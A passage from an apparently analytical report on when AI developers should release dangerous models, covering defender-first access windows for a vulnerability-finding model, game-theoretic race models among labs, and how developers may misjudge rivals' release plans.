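With narrower ranges, controlled access is best at only 7.7 percent of points, less than a quarter of its share with the wider ranges. The percentages therefore depend heavily on which values the analyst considers plausible, and they are not probabilities that a policy is right. The defender-first window is best at 642 points, but at 118 of them its lead is tiny, at less than 0.01.

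The share of points favoring controlled access falls from 25.3 percent in the quarter with the slowest adversaries to 12.9 percent in the quarter with the fastest. It rises from 2.5 percent in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2 percent in the quarter with the most, and falls from 31.5 to 6.5 percent as the benefits of release grow. In this model, how quickly adversaries catch up matters less than how many unskilled people would misuse the AI and how much good it would do. A developer that estimates only how quickly adversaries will catch up may choose the wrong policy even if its estimate is accurate.

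### Whether defenders finish in time

A defender-first window creates a head start only if defenders finish their work before attackers get the capability, whether from a substitute or from the developer's own release. Let μ be the rate at which a selected defender puts protection in place, λ the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ the length of the window. Commey's formula for the chance of finishing in time is

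μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first part is the chance that the defender would finish before the adversary if the window never closed. The second part is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

Suppose μ is 0.5 a year, λ is 4 a year and the window lasts one year, so the defender takes two years on average and the adversary three months. The first part is 0.5/4.5, or 11.1 percent, and the second is 98.9 percent. Their product, the chance of success, is 11 percent. Even an unlimited window would raise it only to 11.1 percent, while doubling the defender's speed would raise it to 20 percent.

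The same formula roughly estimates how much a window could have helped against GLM-5.3. The table treats the 4.7 months GLM-5.3 took to arrive as the average for a substitute, although this is only one case. The two-week row uses Anthropic's average for patching serious bugs. The 63-day row uses the software industry's average repair time, which Landolt and colleagues take from the security firm Edgescan. The last row represents an organisation with old equipment and few staff.

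| Defender's average time to put protection in place | Three-month window | Six-month window | Unlimited window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 63 days | 61% | 68% | 69% |
| One year | 17% | 23% | 28% |

A longer window doesn't help the fastest defenders and helps the slowest only a little. An organisation that cut its average time from a year to 63 days would raise its chance of success within three months from 17 to 61 percent, an improvement no extension could produce.

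The formula describes one typical defender. It leaves out repairs that fail and partners that leak the model. Commey recommends tying a defender-first release to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of important programs covered. If the release is tied only to an end date, that date may pass before anyone is safer.

### How long a head start should last

Landolt and colleagues calculate the best length for a defender-first window in a game between a laboratory, a defender and an adversary. The laboratory moves first by choosing the window's length in weeks, which it cannot change later. The defender gets the new AI model immediately, while the adversary has to use the previous generation until the window ends.

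The two sides then race over one or more software flaws, each taking one action a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The adversary has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Every attempt except shipping can fail, with a probability that depends on the AI model in use. Users install a shipped patch gradually, and all of them have it after nine weeks. Once the adversary has a working exploit, each weekly attack does 1 unit of damage, reduced in proportion to the share of users who have installed the patch.

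The game lasts 48 weeks, and Landolt and colleagues solve it backwards from the end, as in Raiffa's decision tree. For each possible window, this gives the expected damage when both sides play as well as they can. The laboratory then chooses the window that leaves the defender best off after subtracting 0.05 for each week it keeps the model from the public.

Five simulated experts, all played by the language model GPT-5.1 in roles such as malware analyst and compliance officer, estimated the chances of success at each step. They read benchmark results and judged how often each AI model would succeed in a week. Their average estimate for writing an exploit rose from 0.14 with Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.26 with Mythos Preview. Their average for writing a patch rose less, from 0.24 to 0.31.

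A step that succeeds with probability 0.25 a week takes four weeks on average. The times below are totals of the steps for a single flaw, excluding exploits that start from a patch.

| AI model in use | Adversary has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on both sides | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Opus 4.6 on both sides | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Mythos Preview on both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
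| Mythos Preview for the defender, Opus 4.6 for the adversary | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides use GPT-4o, the defender ships a patch before the adversary has an exploit. Better models speed up both sides but help the adversary more, so when both use Mythos Preview, the adversary has an exploit three weeks before the patch ships. If the defender gets Mythos Preview first, the patch again ships before the exploit is ready. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from having a more capable model than adversaries, but hardly benefit from an improvement that both sides receive at once.

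For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best delay before public release is 24 weeks. It lowers attack frequency from 0.34 under immediate release to 0.27, the same as when both sides have GPT-4o. The defender gains 3.48, roughly the damage from three and a half weeks of attacks on a flaw nobody has patched. Withholding the model carries a penalty of 0.05 per week, or 1.2 over 24 weeks, so the net value of waiting in this analysis is about 2.3.

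The 24-week figure is much less certain than the finding that some window is better than none. The best window is 24 weeks with two flaws but 12 weeks with one. It also depends on the cost of 0.05 a week, which Landolt and colleagues chose because no public data exist. When they varied the panel's estimates at random 150 times, having a window was better than having none in 95 percent of the trials. But the panel's five experts were the same language model reading the same evidence, so they probably shared many errors, and the differences between their answers may understate the uncertainty.

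The model includes no rival laboratories, so the head start always lasts as long as the developer wants. A 24-week window starting on 7 April 2026 would have ended on 22 September. GLM-5.3's weights appeared about 20 weeks after the restriction began. Attackers would therefore have had a possible substitute for the last three or four weeks, or for most of the window if GPT-5.5 counts as a substitute.

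A laboratory could not have known when a substitute would appear. If a substitute takes 4.7 months on average and can arrive at any time, the formula for average postponement gives defenders an average head start of about 14 weeks from a 24-week window. They have a 31 percent chance of getting the full 24 weeks. A laboratory with rivals would therefore do better to keep the right to end the window early.

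### What the partners did with Mythos Preview

These models assume that defenders with early access will repair more flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) tests this using public records of software flaws. It compares 13 companies and organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using any of its AI models.

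Compared with the Chinese firms, those with access each disclosed about 36 more flaws a month, more than doubling their earlier average of 29. The number of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Before access, the average firm published 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found, and afterwards it published 32. Most of the new disclosures had not waited long for publication, which suggests the firms were finding new flaws and not just clearing a backlog.

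The size of the effect depends on the comparison. When Mosk compared the same organisations with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was about 40 percent and less certain. That comparison had to end in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June, so it leaves out the later period, when disclosures rose most. The comparison with Chinese firms covers a longer period, but those firms are smaller and follow different disclosure rules. They also had weaker AI models of their own, so the study measures the added benefit of Mythos Preview over those models.

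The evidence on attacks is encouraging, but it does not show that attacks became rarer. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds from an earlier 1.4 percent, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. If disclosures rise by 120 percent and the number of exploited flaws stays the same, the share falls by 55 percent. Most of the fall therefore shows that defenders found many flaws that attackers were not using, and that publishing them did not lead to more attacks. Attacks might have increased without the extra repairs.

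A defender-first window may indirectly help organisations without the model by freeing skilled people to examine their software. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, now had to compete with security teams using Mythos Preview. Those who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products.

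Outsiders may still be worse off than the partners. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that price, infrastructure or another state's export decision can leave a country's defenders without models as good as those its adversaries use. A longer window helps these defenders only if someone else protects them in the meantime or they can prepare without the model.

### Spending the time on adaptation

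Defenders can do much of the useful preparation without access to the new model. Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between the first model with a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Once somebody has reached a level of capability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly, so permanently keeping it from everyone else would require increasingly intrusive controls. Toner recommends using the buffer to make society harder to harm.

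The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls over time. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The paper recommends staged releases because they give society more time to adapt.

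Bernardi and colleagues divide defensive measures into those that prevent harmful use, those that stop it from succeeding and those that limit the damage. To defend against a cyberattack on a power grid, governments can agree to pursue attackers across borders, operators can repair flaws in their systems, and hospitals can install backup generators. The generators work even if the attacker uses a flaw that the operators haven't found. For biological threats, Toner, who claims no expertise in the field, suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, preparing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment.

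Defenders' preparations can work regardless of which model an attacker uses, which makes it less important who releases first. A backup generator protects a hospital equally well whether the attacker uses Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 or no AI at all. A developer that counts only the harm from its own model will therefore undervalue the preparation that a delay allows, because that preparation also reduces harm from rivals' models.

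But defenders can use the time only if they have the staff and money. Mosk found no sign that the partners had become slower at fixing flaws reported by outsiders, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. That evidence covers only flaws that the partners both fixed and disclosed. There were only about 470 extra disclosures a month. At that rate, disclosing the 10,000 serious flaws that the partners found in the first month or so would take 21 months. This is not a forecast, because some of the flaws may never need a public notice, but repairs could still lag well behind discoveries.

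Volunteers who maintain open-source software had less spare capacity, and reports had already overwhelmed some of them by late May. Giving those volunteers a better tool for finding flaws would add to their backlog of reports. They would need help checking reports and writing and testing patches. Similarly, in the model by Landolt and colleagues, the defender's speed at writing and testing patches affects the damage more than any other capability on either side.

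When repairs are the bottleneck, adding staff can achieve more than a longer delay. Suppose a team knows of 1,200 flaws and can repair 100 a month, and a rival's release arrives after five months on average. A six-month delay gives the team an average of 3.5 months before attackers have the capability, enough for about 350 repairs. Extending the delay to twelve months raises this to about 455. Keeping the six-month delay but doubling the team raises it to about 700. The team should also repair the most dangerous flaws first, since it will probably not finish.

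The US government has begun to address part of this problem. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects and checks flaws found with AI and passes the most urgent ones to government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its first announcement did not include the number of flaws repaired as a result.

A patch protects users only once they install it. Mosk could see when vendors released patches but not when customers applied them. In the model by Landolt and colleagues, attackers stop reverse-engineering patches if nearly all users install them within about two weeks rather than nine weeks. A vendor that makes updates automatic may therefore gain more from a short delay than one that finds twice as many flaws.

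Some kinds of preparation take far longer than any of the delays so far. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after the evidence was clear, and that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short to avoid catastrophic attacks, and limits the argument to misuse because people have much less experience adapting to machines that might escape human control.

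Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the wide release of a dangerous capability or by forecasting the capability earlier. If hospitals and software companies had known in January 2026 that models would soon write working exploits, they could have started preparing three months before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and nobody would have had to hold back a model to give them that time.

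## How a developer's decision changes what its rivals do

Competitors also hear that a capability is coming, and they may hurry to match it. The calculations so far leave out such reactions because they use a fixed chance, q, that the rival releases a substitute during the developer's three-month test.

A developer deciding whether to wait needs to know how likely a rival is to release if the developer waits. A developer that has always released promptly has only ever seen how rivals behave when it releases. If its launches spur them on, it might put q at 0.8 when the chance would be only 0.3 if it held back. With perfect substitutes, the running example gives these values:

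| Chance of a rival release if the developer waits (q) | Value of waiting | If the developer discounts only the harm | If the developer also loses 5 when a rival releases first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | −3.2 | −2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −4.6 | −3.7 |

A developer that discounts harm and benefit equally should wait in every row, so using 0.8 instead of 0.3 makes it undervalue waiting but doesn't change its choice. The mistake does change the choice of a developer that discounts only the harm, or one that would lose business to a rival. The bottom row covers the case where waiting makes a rival release more likely, because the rival sees the delay as a chance to be first.

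Critics say that arguments for racing are self-fulfilling, and the last column shows how that could happen. A developer with the private loss in that column releases whenever it puts q above about 0.62. Suppose its rival follows the same rule. If each thinks the other has an 80 percent chance of releasing, both release. If each thinks the chance is 30 percent, both wait. The models, the tests and the danger are the same in both cases, and each developer's action seems to confirm the other's estimate.

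### How one release hastens another

A release shows rivals what is possible, which saves them from spending money on ideas that fail. But a published description can show them this even while the developer withholds the model, as happened with the copying of GPT-2.

Rivals can also train models on a released model's outputs. Lawfare argues that companies copy, distil and reverse-engineer AI knowledge so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. A delay protects better against this kind of copying, because rivals can't collect a model's outputs until they have access to it.

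A popular product brings customers and money to the whole industry. OpenAI concluded in its 2023 *GPT-4 System Card* that GPT-4 was most likely to affect other countries by increasing demand for competitors' products there.

A release can frighten rivals into hurrying. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, competitors tried to speed up or bypass their internal safety and ethics reviews, and Google created a "green lane" for faster releases. Earlier versions of the underlying model were already available, so the public's enthusiasm probably shocked rivals more than the technology did.

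There is some experimental evidence for this reaction. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race that lasted at least five rounds and then ended at random. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. A game is very different from a company's release decision, but the result is consistent with what happened after ChatGPT.

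The formula leaves out the harm that releasing now does by putting this kind of pressure on rivals. In the running example, a three-month test is worth 8 to the world when there is no substitute. If a release made a rival 25 percentage points more likely to skip such a test on its own next model, the expected loss to the world would be 2. The value of waiting would then rise by up to 2, though by less if the developer's later release put the same pressure on the rival.

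Rivals can influence how a company releases a model as well as when. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who study AI governance, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that the success of Chinese open models had already changed American companies' decisions about open releases, including OpenAI's. A change in whether a model is released openly could matter more than a few months' difference in timing.

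Rivals may also copy a developer's restraint. Z.ai may have followed Anthropic's example when it briefly held back GLM-5.3's weights, or it may have had a similar model of its own and seen the same reasons for caution.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI tried to predict how much the release of GPT-4 would speed up its competitors. It recruited forecasters with good track records and asked them how changes to the launch would affect concrete signs of acceleration. OpenAI worried that a race would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring more advanced AI sooner. This was one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before the launch.

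The forecasters predicted that delaying the release another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI added that recent launches had shown the limits of a quiet launch, especially when a new capability is easy for people to use. It did not explain why it decided against the longer delay.

The forecast is evidence against treating rivals' behavior as fixed, and OpenAI had little commercial reason to want that answer. But OpenAI called the method experimental and published no probabilities, so the size of the effect is unknown. A delay would reduce acceleration whether it cut q from 0.8 to 0.75 or to 0.3, but it would raise the value of waiting by 0.4 in the first case and by 4 in the second.

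### Pre-emption

Pre-emption means acting earlier than one otherwise would because a rival might act first. Suppose two developers have the same unfinished model, and only the first to release it earns anything. A release in January would earn nothing, and each month of work adds 2 to the earnings, up to 10 in June. A developer with no rival would wait until June. But if one developer plans to release in June, the other can earn 8 by releasing in May. The first then prefers to release in April, and so on back to the start of the year. They give up nearly five months of work, and neither gains by it.

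Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analysed this problem for firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. With two firms, the threat of pre-emption drives them to compete for the lead until leading is no more profitable than following. If going first brings little gain, both may instead adopt late, on the date that is best for them jointly. The equal-profit result does not generally hold with more than two firms.

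Competition can even make firms wait longer than they would alone. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 2000, published in a journal in 2002) models two firms deciding when to start research on the same patent. The patent's value rises and falls unpredictably, which gives each firm a reason to wait. Once a firm invests, it has a constant chance per unit of time of making the discovery, and the first firm to make it gets the patent's entire value.

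Depending on the model's parameters, either one firm invests early to get ahead and the other follows later, or both hold back because the first to invest would provoke the other into investing too. Weeds compares firms that hold back to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one starts the sprint. These firms can invest later than a single firm would, and the first investment comes later than it would if the two cooperated fully.

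A small change to the January-to-June example has the same effect. If each developer can respond to the other's release with its own on the same day, and the two then share the earnings, releasing in May earns each of them 4 and waiting until June earns each 5, so neither releases early. An AI developer whose rival has a finished model ready may therefore have less reason to hurry than one whose rival is six months behind. However, the firms in Weeds's model delay to protect their profits, and nothing in the model makes them spend the time on safety.

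A lead can also discourage rivals. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found conditions under which even a tiny head start lets one firm shut out the rest. The outcome depends on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. AI developers have caught up with each other so often that few are likely to give up because of one release.

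### Safety in a race with many teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

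A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. The *enmity* e measures how much the teams mind losing to each other, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But it also causes more disasters in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The two balance when

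s = μ/(e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and cause a disaster 60 percent of the time. The model's formulas for the other cases give the rest of this table:

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
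|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every column, a disaster is more likely when there are more teams. A release that draws new companies into the industry could therefore do harm even if the released model is safe. Gan cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that is consistent with this. In that model, dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

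When every team knows every team's capability, the strongest always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. If the second team is close behind, the winner takes very few precautions. Halving the enmity between teams from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster for two fully informed teams from 42 to 23 percent.

As an exception to the usual pattern, adding teams can lower the chance of disaster when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 percent.

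*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either race or observe a moratorium. Racing lowers a country's safety level from 1 to 0.85 and raises its chance of winning, but the gain is smaller when the technology is less predictable. If two equal countries each start with a 50 percent chance, racing alone raises a country's chance to 73 percent when uncertainty is low (σ = 0.15) and to 57 percent when it is higher (σ = 0.5). A developer that is unsure what wins the market should likewise expect to gain less from skipping tests.

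Both models have a single winner, but commercial developers release new AI systems every few months, so they can see what others have done and respond. This gives them more chances to punish a rival that rushes or reward one that waits.

### Whether each would wait if the other did

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, ask when companies would develop AI carefully despite competing. They distinguish two games that can look alike from outside. In a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each company does better by cutting corners whatever the other does. In a *Stag Hunt*, each company would rather be careful if it expected the other to be careful too, and cuts corners only because it doesn't expect that.

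The developer with a private loss of 5 is in a Stag Hunt. It becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma if releasing ahead of a waiting rival also brings the developer a gain of 10:

| What the developer does | Worth to it if the rival waits | Worth to it if the rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | −5 |
| Release, with no gain from being first | 0 | 0 |
| Release, with a gain of 10 from being first | 10 | 0 |

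With no gain from being first, the developer should wait if it thinks the rival has at least a 38 percent chance of waiting. With a gain of 10, it should release whatever it expects the rival to do, because releasing is better in both columns. A promise from the rival to wait would therefore be enough to justify waiting only in the first case.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust, a larger shared gain from cooperating, a smaller loss for a company that holds back when the other does not, a smaller gain from exploiting the other's restraint, and a larger shared loss if nobody cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, if both developers would lose 3 when both release, perhaps because governments would then impose stricter rules, the trust needed for cooperation falls from 38 to 20 percent. If instead the loss of 5 from holding back alone were halved, the trust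 needed would fall to 24 percent.

Anything that solves a Prisoner's Dilemma also solves a Stag Hunt, but not the other way round. When companies meet repeatedly, though, the fear of retaliation can make a Prisoner's Dilemma more like a Stag Hunt. Companies that move in turn should also estimate separately how likely the other is to cooperate if they cooperate and how likely it is to defect if they defect. A single q, estimated without regard to the developer's own choice, doesn't capture this difference.

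Outsiders can't easily tell which game AI developers are playing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, suggest that the game depends on how large the danger is. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace and sets a threshold for how far AI can go without danger. If the more advanced firm passes the threshold, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

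The firms race when the risk of disaster is low. When it is high, constant racing does not last, because a firm would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did. At risks in between, either constant racing or slowing can last. In one example with a middling risk, the formulas give each firm a payoff of 0.400 if both keep to the threshold from a level start and 0.345 if both race. But a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340, so it slows only if it expects the rival to do the same.

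The firms in the model count only their own profits, and would show more restraint if they also cared about harm to others. For given profits, racing is the only lasting outcome when the danger is low. Under the model, it is therefore hard for a developer to maintain both that AI is extremely dangerous and that competition leaves it no choice. The developer could argue that its rivals underestimate the danger, but then showing them the evidence might slow them down.

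Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's latest models only after a delay. Suppose disaster occurs at a constant rate of 0.9 above the threshold, with the other numbers as before. A firm that races while its rival keeps pacing forever gets 0.417, slightly more than the 0.400 from joint restraint. If the rival notices at once and races too, the firm gets 0.345. Whether a firm gains by racing therefore depends on how long its rival takes to notice.

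This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information raises the risk. In their model, teams choose a safety level only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see, and each has a reason to hold back because its rival may respond. That assumption is more realistic for companies that release several models a year. Even so, a developer that publishes test results showing a rival close behind may provoke a race unless it also shows that it is prepared to wait.

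### Talk of a race

If trust affects the outcome, what people say about their rivals does too. In the Stag Hunt above, a developer will wait if it thinks its rival has a 50 percent chance of waiting, but will release if it thinks the chance is 30 percent. A year of speeches about an unstoppable race could lower its estimate from 50 to 30 percent without any change in the technology.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that talk of a race carries risks separate from those of an actual race. It could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and increase the chance of conflict between states. They wanted researchers to describe AI development in ways that encourage cooperation instead. Askell and colleagues similarly warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can make that assumption true, though they often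 make it themselves to keep the analysis simple.

In the 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke applied the argument to the supposed race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most mental work. They argued that China did not appear to be in this race. Its leaders had not made AGI a national target, there was no sign of a huge state project, and official plans focused on using AI throughout the economy. They wrote that the real race was among American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

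Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's description of the race for decisive advantage as a "dangerous fiction" that could fulfil itself. Its author, who has written a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives an example from a 2025 conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant there complained that the opening line of the new American AI plan, which declared a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is one person's account, but it describes the kind of reaction that would make a false belief come true.

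Fear of falling behind may also lead people to accept more danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to tolerate a more than 10 percent chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

But a developer choosing a release date needs to predict what particular companies will do, and a government's plans are a poor guide to that. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. Z.ai and Moonshot released strong open models within months of Mythos Preview, whatever Beijing's priorities were. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument counts against claims that the Chinese state will respond to every American delay by speeding up, but it gives much less reason to think that q is low for a model that finds software flaws.

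### Rivals that would release anyway

Some rivals will ignore a delay. They may have investors to satisfy, think the danger is exaggerated, or have set a launch date months before. A developer with several competitors has to consider each of them. Suppose one rival has a 50 percent chance of releasing during the three months whatever the developer does, and a second has a 60 percent chance if the developer releases but 10 percent if it waits. The chance that at least one of them releases is then 80 percent if the developer releases and 55 percent if it waits. The value of waiting is 3.6, well above the 1.6 for rivals whose plans don't depend on the developer's, but below the 5.6 for a more responsive industry.

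Rivals might respond to a delay if they knew about it, but from outside, a company holding back a finished model looks much like one that has not finished. If a rival has a 40 percent chance of noticing and believing the restraint, and q is 0.3 when it does and 0.8 when it does not, the average q is 0.6 and the value of waiting is 3.2. The developer can raise that chance by announcing the delay, but rivals also learn from the announcement what they could build. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff when it publicised what Mythos Preview could do. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within the same month, probably too soon for the announcement to have influenced the release much either way.

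### Keeping influence by keeping up

A developer may also fear that if it falls behind, less careful companies will take its place and nobody will listen to its views on safety. Anthropic makes this kind of argument against pausing alone. Askell and colleagues allow for it in their analysis. A cautious company that expects harm if a reckless one gets ahead has more to lose by showing restraint alone. It might even release a system it considers worse than releasing nothing, if it thought the rival's would be worse.

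Suppose the world loses x, through the developer's reduced influence, whenever a rival releases first. The value of waiting is then

8 × (1 − q) − q × x.

At q = 0.8, the developer should release if x is above 2. At q = 0.3, x would have to be above 18.7, nearly twice the total expected value of releasing now (10). The argument from influence therefore depends on how accurately the developer can estimate what rivals would do if it waited.

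A developer that releases without delay to protect its influence needs a reason to think that a single delay would greatly reduce that influence. Askell and colleagues note that companies often do well by entering a market second, because they can learn from the first company's research and mistakes. They also doubt that AI development has a definite finish line. If it has none, a company that is late with one model can compete again with the next. A long series of delays would threaten its position more, as would a single delay while customers were choosing a supplier for years to come.

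In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks people who favour racing to AGI what they would do after winning. Even if they beat China by a year or two, in a race that their own racing may have created, their rivals will keep catching up. The same question applies to a company. A lead makes the world safer only if the company at some point uses it, for example to test a model for longer than it could with a rival close behind. A company that releases early every time a rival comes close never uses its lead.

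Leading developers can affect what others do. If Anthropic's example was part of the reason OpenAI began giving selected partners early access, then Anthropic gained influence over safety by holding a model back. Defenders of the argument are right that Anthropic needed a leading model to do this.

### Telling the cases apart

Past releases can mislead a developer about how its decision affects rivals, because companies often release together when the same chips or techniques reach all of them. Suppose new chips arrive in half of all quarters. Two developers each release with probability 0.9 in a quarter with new chips and 0.1 in a quarter without, regardless of what the other does. On average, the second releases in 82 percent of the quarters when the first does and 18 percent of the quarters when it does not. The first might conclude that waiting would cut q to 0.18. But if it has the new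 chips and a finished model, the second probably has them too, and q is 0.9 whether the first waits or not.

Researchers can learn more from delays with causes inside one company, such as OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic's delay in training a model while it improved its security. With access to rivals' internal schedules, they could check whether launch dates or testing periods changed after each delay. If rivals slowed down after delays they knew about but not after hidden ones, the main obstacle to a wider slowdown would be that rivals don't know about some delays. If rivals never changed their plans, a developer would be right to treat those plans as fixed.

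To tell a Stag Hunt from a Prisoner's Dilemma, one would have to know what a company does when it is confident that its rivals are waiting. A company that still releases at once is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, or does not believe in the danger. A company's testing budget would be a useful clue, since a company that expects to use the extra time has to pay for staff and computing power in advance.

Developers could also repeat OpenAI's forecasting exercise and publish the numbers. They would ask forecasters for the chance of a rival release within three months if the developer releases now, and the chance if it waits. Each decision would test only one of the two forecasts, because the developer either releases or waits. But over twenty or thirty decisions by several companies, including some to wait, the results would show whether forecasters can predict rivals' reactions, and whether the two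 chances differ by closer to 5 percentage points or 50.

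## Why developers may overstate the chance that someone else will release

A developer usually has a stake in its forecast of rivals' plans, because it loses revenue and market position by waiting, while most of the harm from a dangerous model falls on other people. The same developer estimates q, the chance that a rival releases a substitute during the wait, and h, the share of the harm that its own release would still add. A high q and a low h each give it a reason to release, which is already in its commercial interest. Critics therefore call the argument from competition self-serving.

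### How little bias it takes

The developer that values the public's gains as much as its own, but loses 5 if a rival releases first, waits if q is below about 0.62. Waiting is worth 0.2 to it at q = 0.60 and −0.45 at q = 0.65. If the arrival rate is constant, rivals take 3.3 months on average to release at the first value of q and 2.9 months at the second, so a change of less than two weeks in the estimated average time reverses the decision.

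Nobody can forecast a competitor's launch that precisely. The GPT-2 and Mythos Preview cases gave a range of 2 to 45 months for the mean arrival time, so q for a three-month delay could be anywhere from 78 percent down to 6 percent. A developer could in good faith pick a figure on either side of the threshold.

Small errors in several estimates also add up. In the table below, the same developer changes one estimate at a time and keeps the earlier changes.

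| Estimate changed | From | To | Value of waiting to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.1 |
| Chance of a rival release (q) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Share of harm still added (h) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Share of benefit still added (b) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the model is dangerous (p) | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.6 |

Each estimate changes by at most 0.1, and a colleague reviewing any one of them would probably accept it. But together the changes turn a decision to wait into a decision to release. Under the original estimates, waiting was worth 5.6 to the public.

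This can happen without dishonesty, because the two kinds of error harm different people. Suppose the rival's model would be a perfect substitute. If the developer puts q at 0.8 when it is really 0.3, it releases, and the public misses a gain of 5.6. If it puts q at 0.3 when it is really 0.8, it waits, and the public gains 1.6 but the developer loses 4 on average. A manager who is careful with the company's money will worry more about the second error.

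### Experiments on the excuse

Economists have studied how people behave when they can say that someone else would do the same thing anyway. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 if they agreed to the killing of a healthy mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse, and others decided in groups of eight without knowing what the rest would choose. Everyone in a group who agreed received €10, and all eight mice died if even one person agreed. The mice were surplus animals that laboratories normally gas, so the experiment saved some of them, but participants learned this only afterwards.

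In an earlier version of the study under the same title, Falk and Szech (2017) also describe an experiment without animals. Participants could keep €10 or have €15 donated to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, if one person kept the money, all eight donations were cancelled. Some groups chose simultaneously, and in others people chose in turn after seeing the earlier choices.

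| Setting | People | Share who took the money |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, deciding alone | 124 | 46.0% |
| Mouse, group of eight | 128 | 58.6% |
| Charity, deciding alone | 121 | 39.7% |
| Charity, group of eight at once | 120 | 58.3% |
| Charity, group of eight in turn | 240 | 72.1% |

At least one person in each of the 16 mouse groups agreed, so all of the groups' mice died. The difference between 46.0 and 58.6 percent probably understates the effect, because people in the groups were deciding about eight mice rather than one. Falk and colleagues estimate that only about 9 percent of people deciding alone would have agreed to the death of eight mice.

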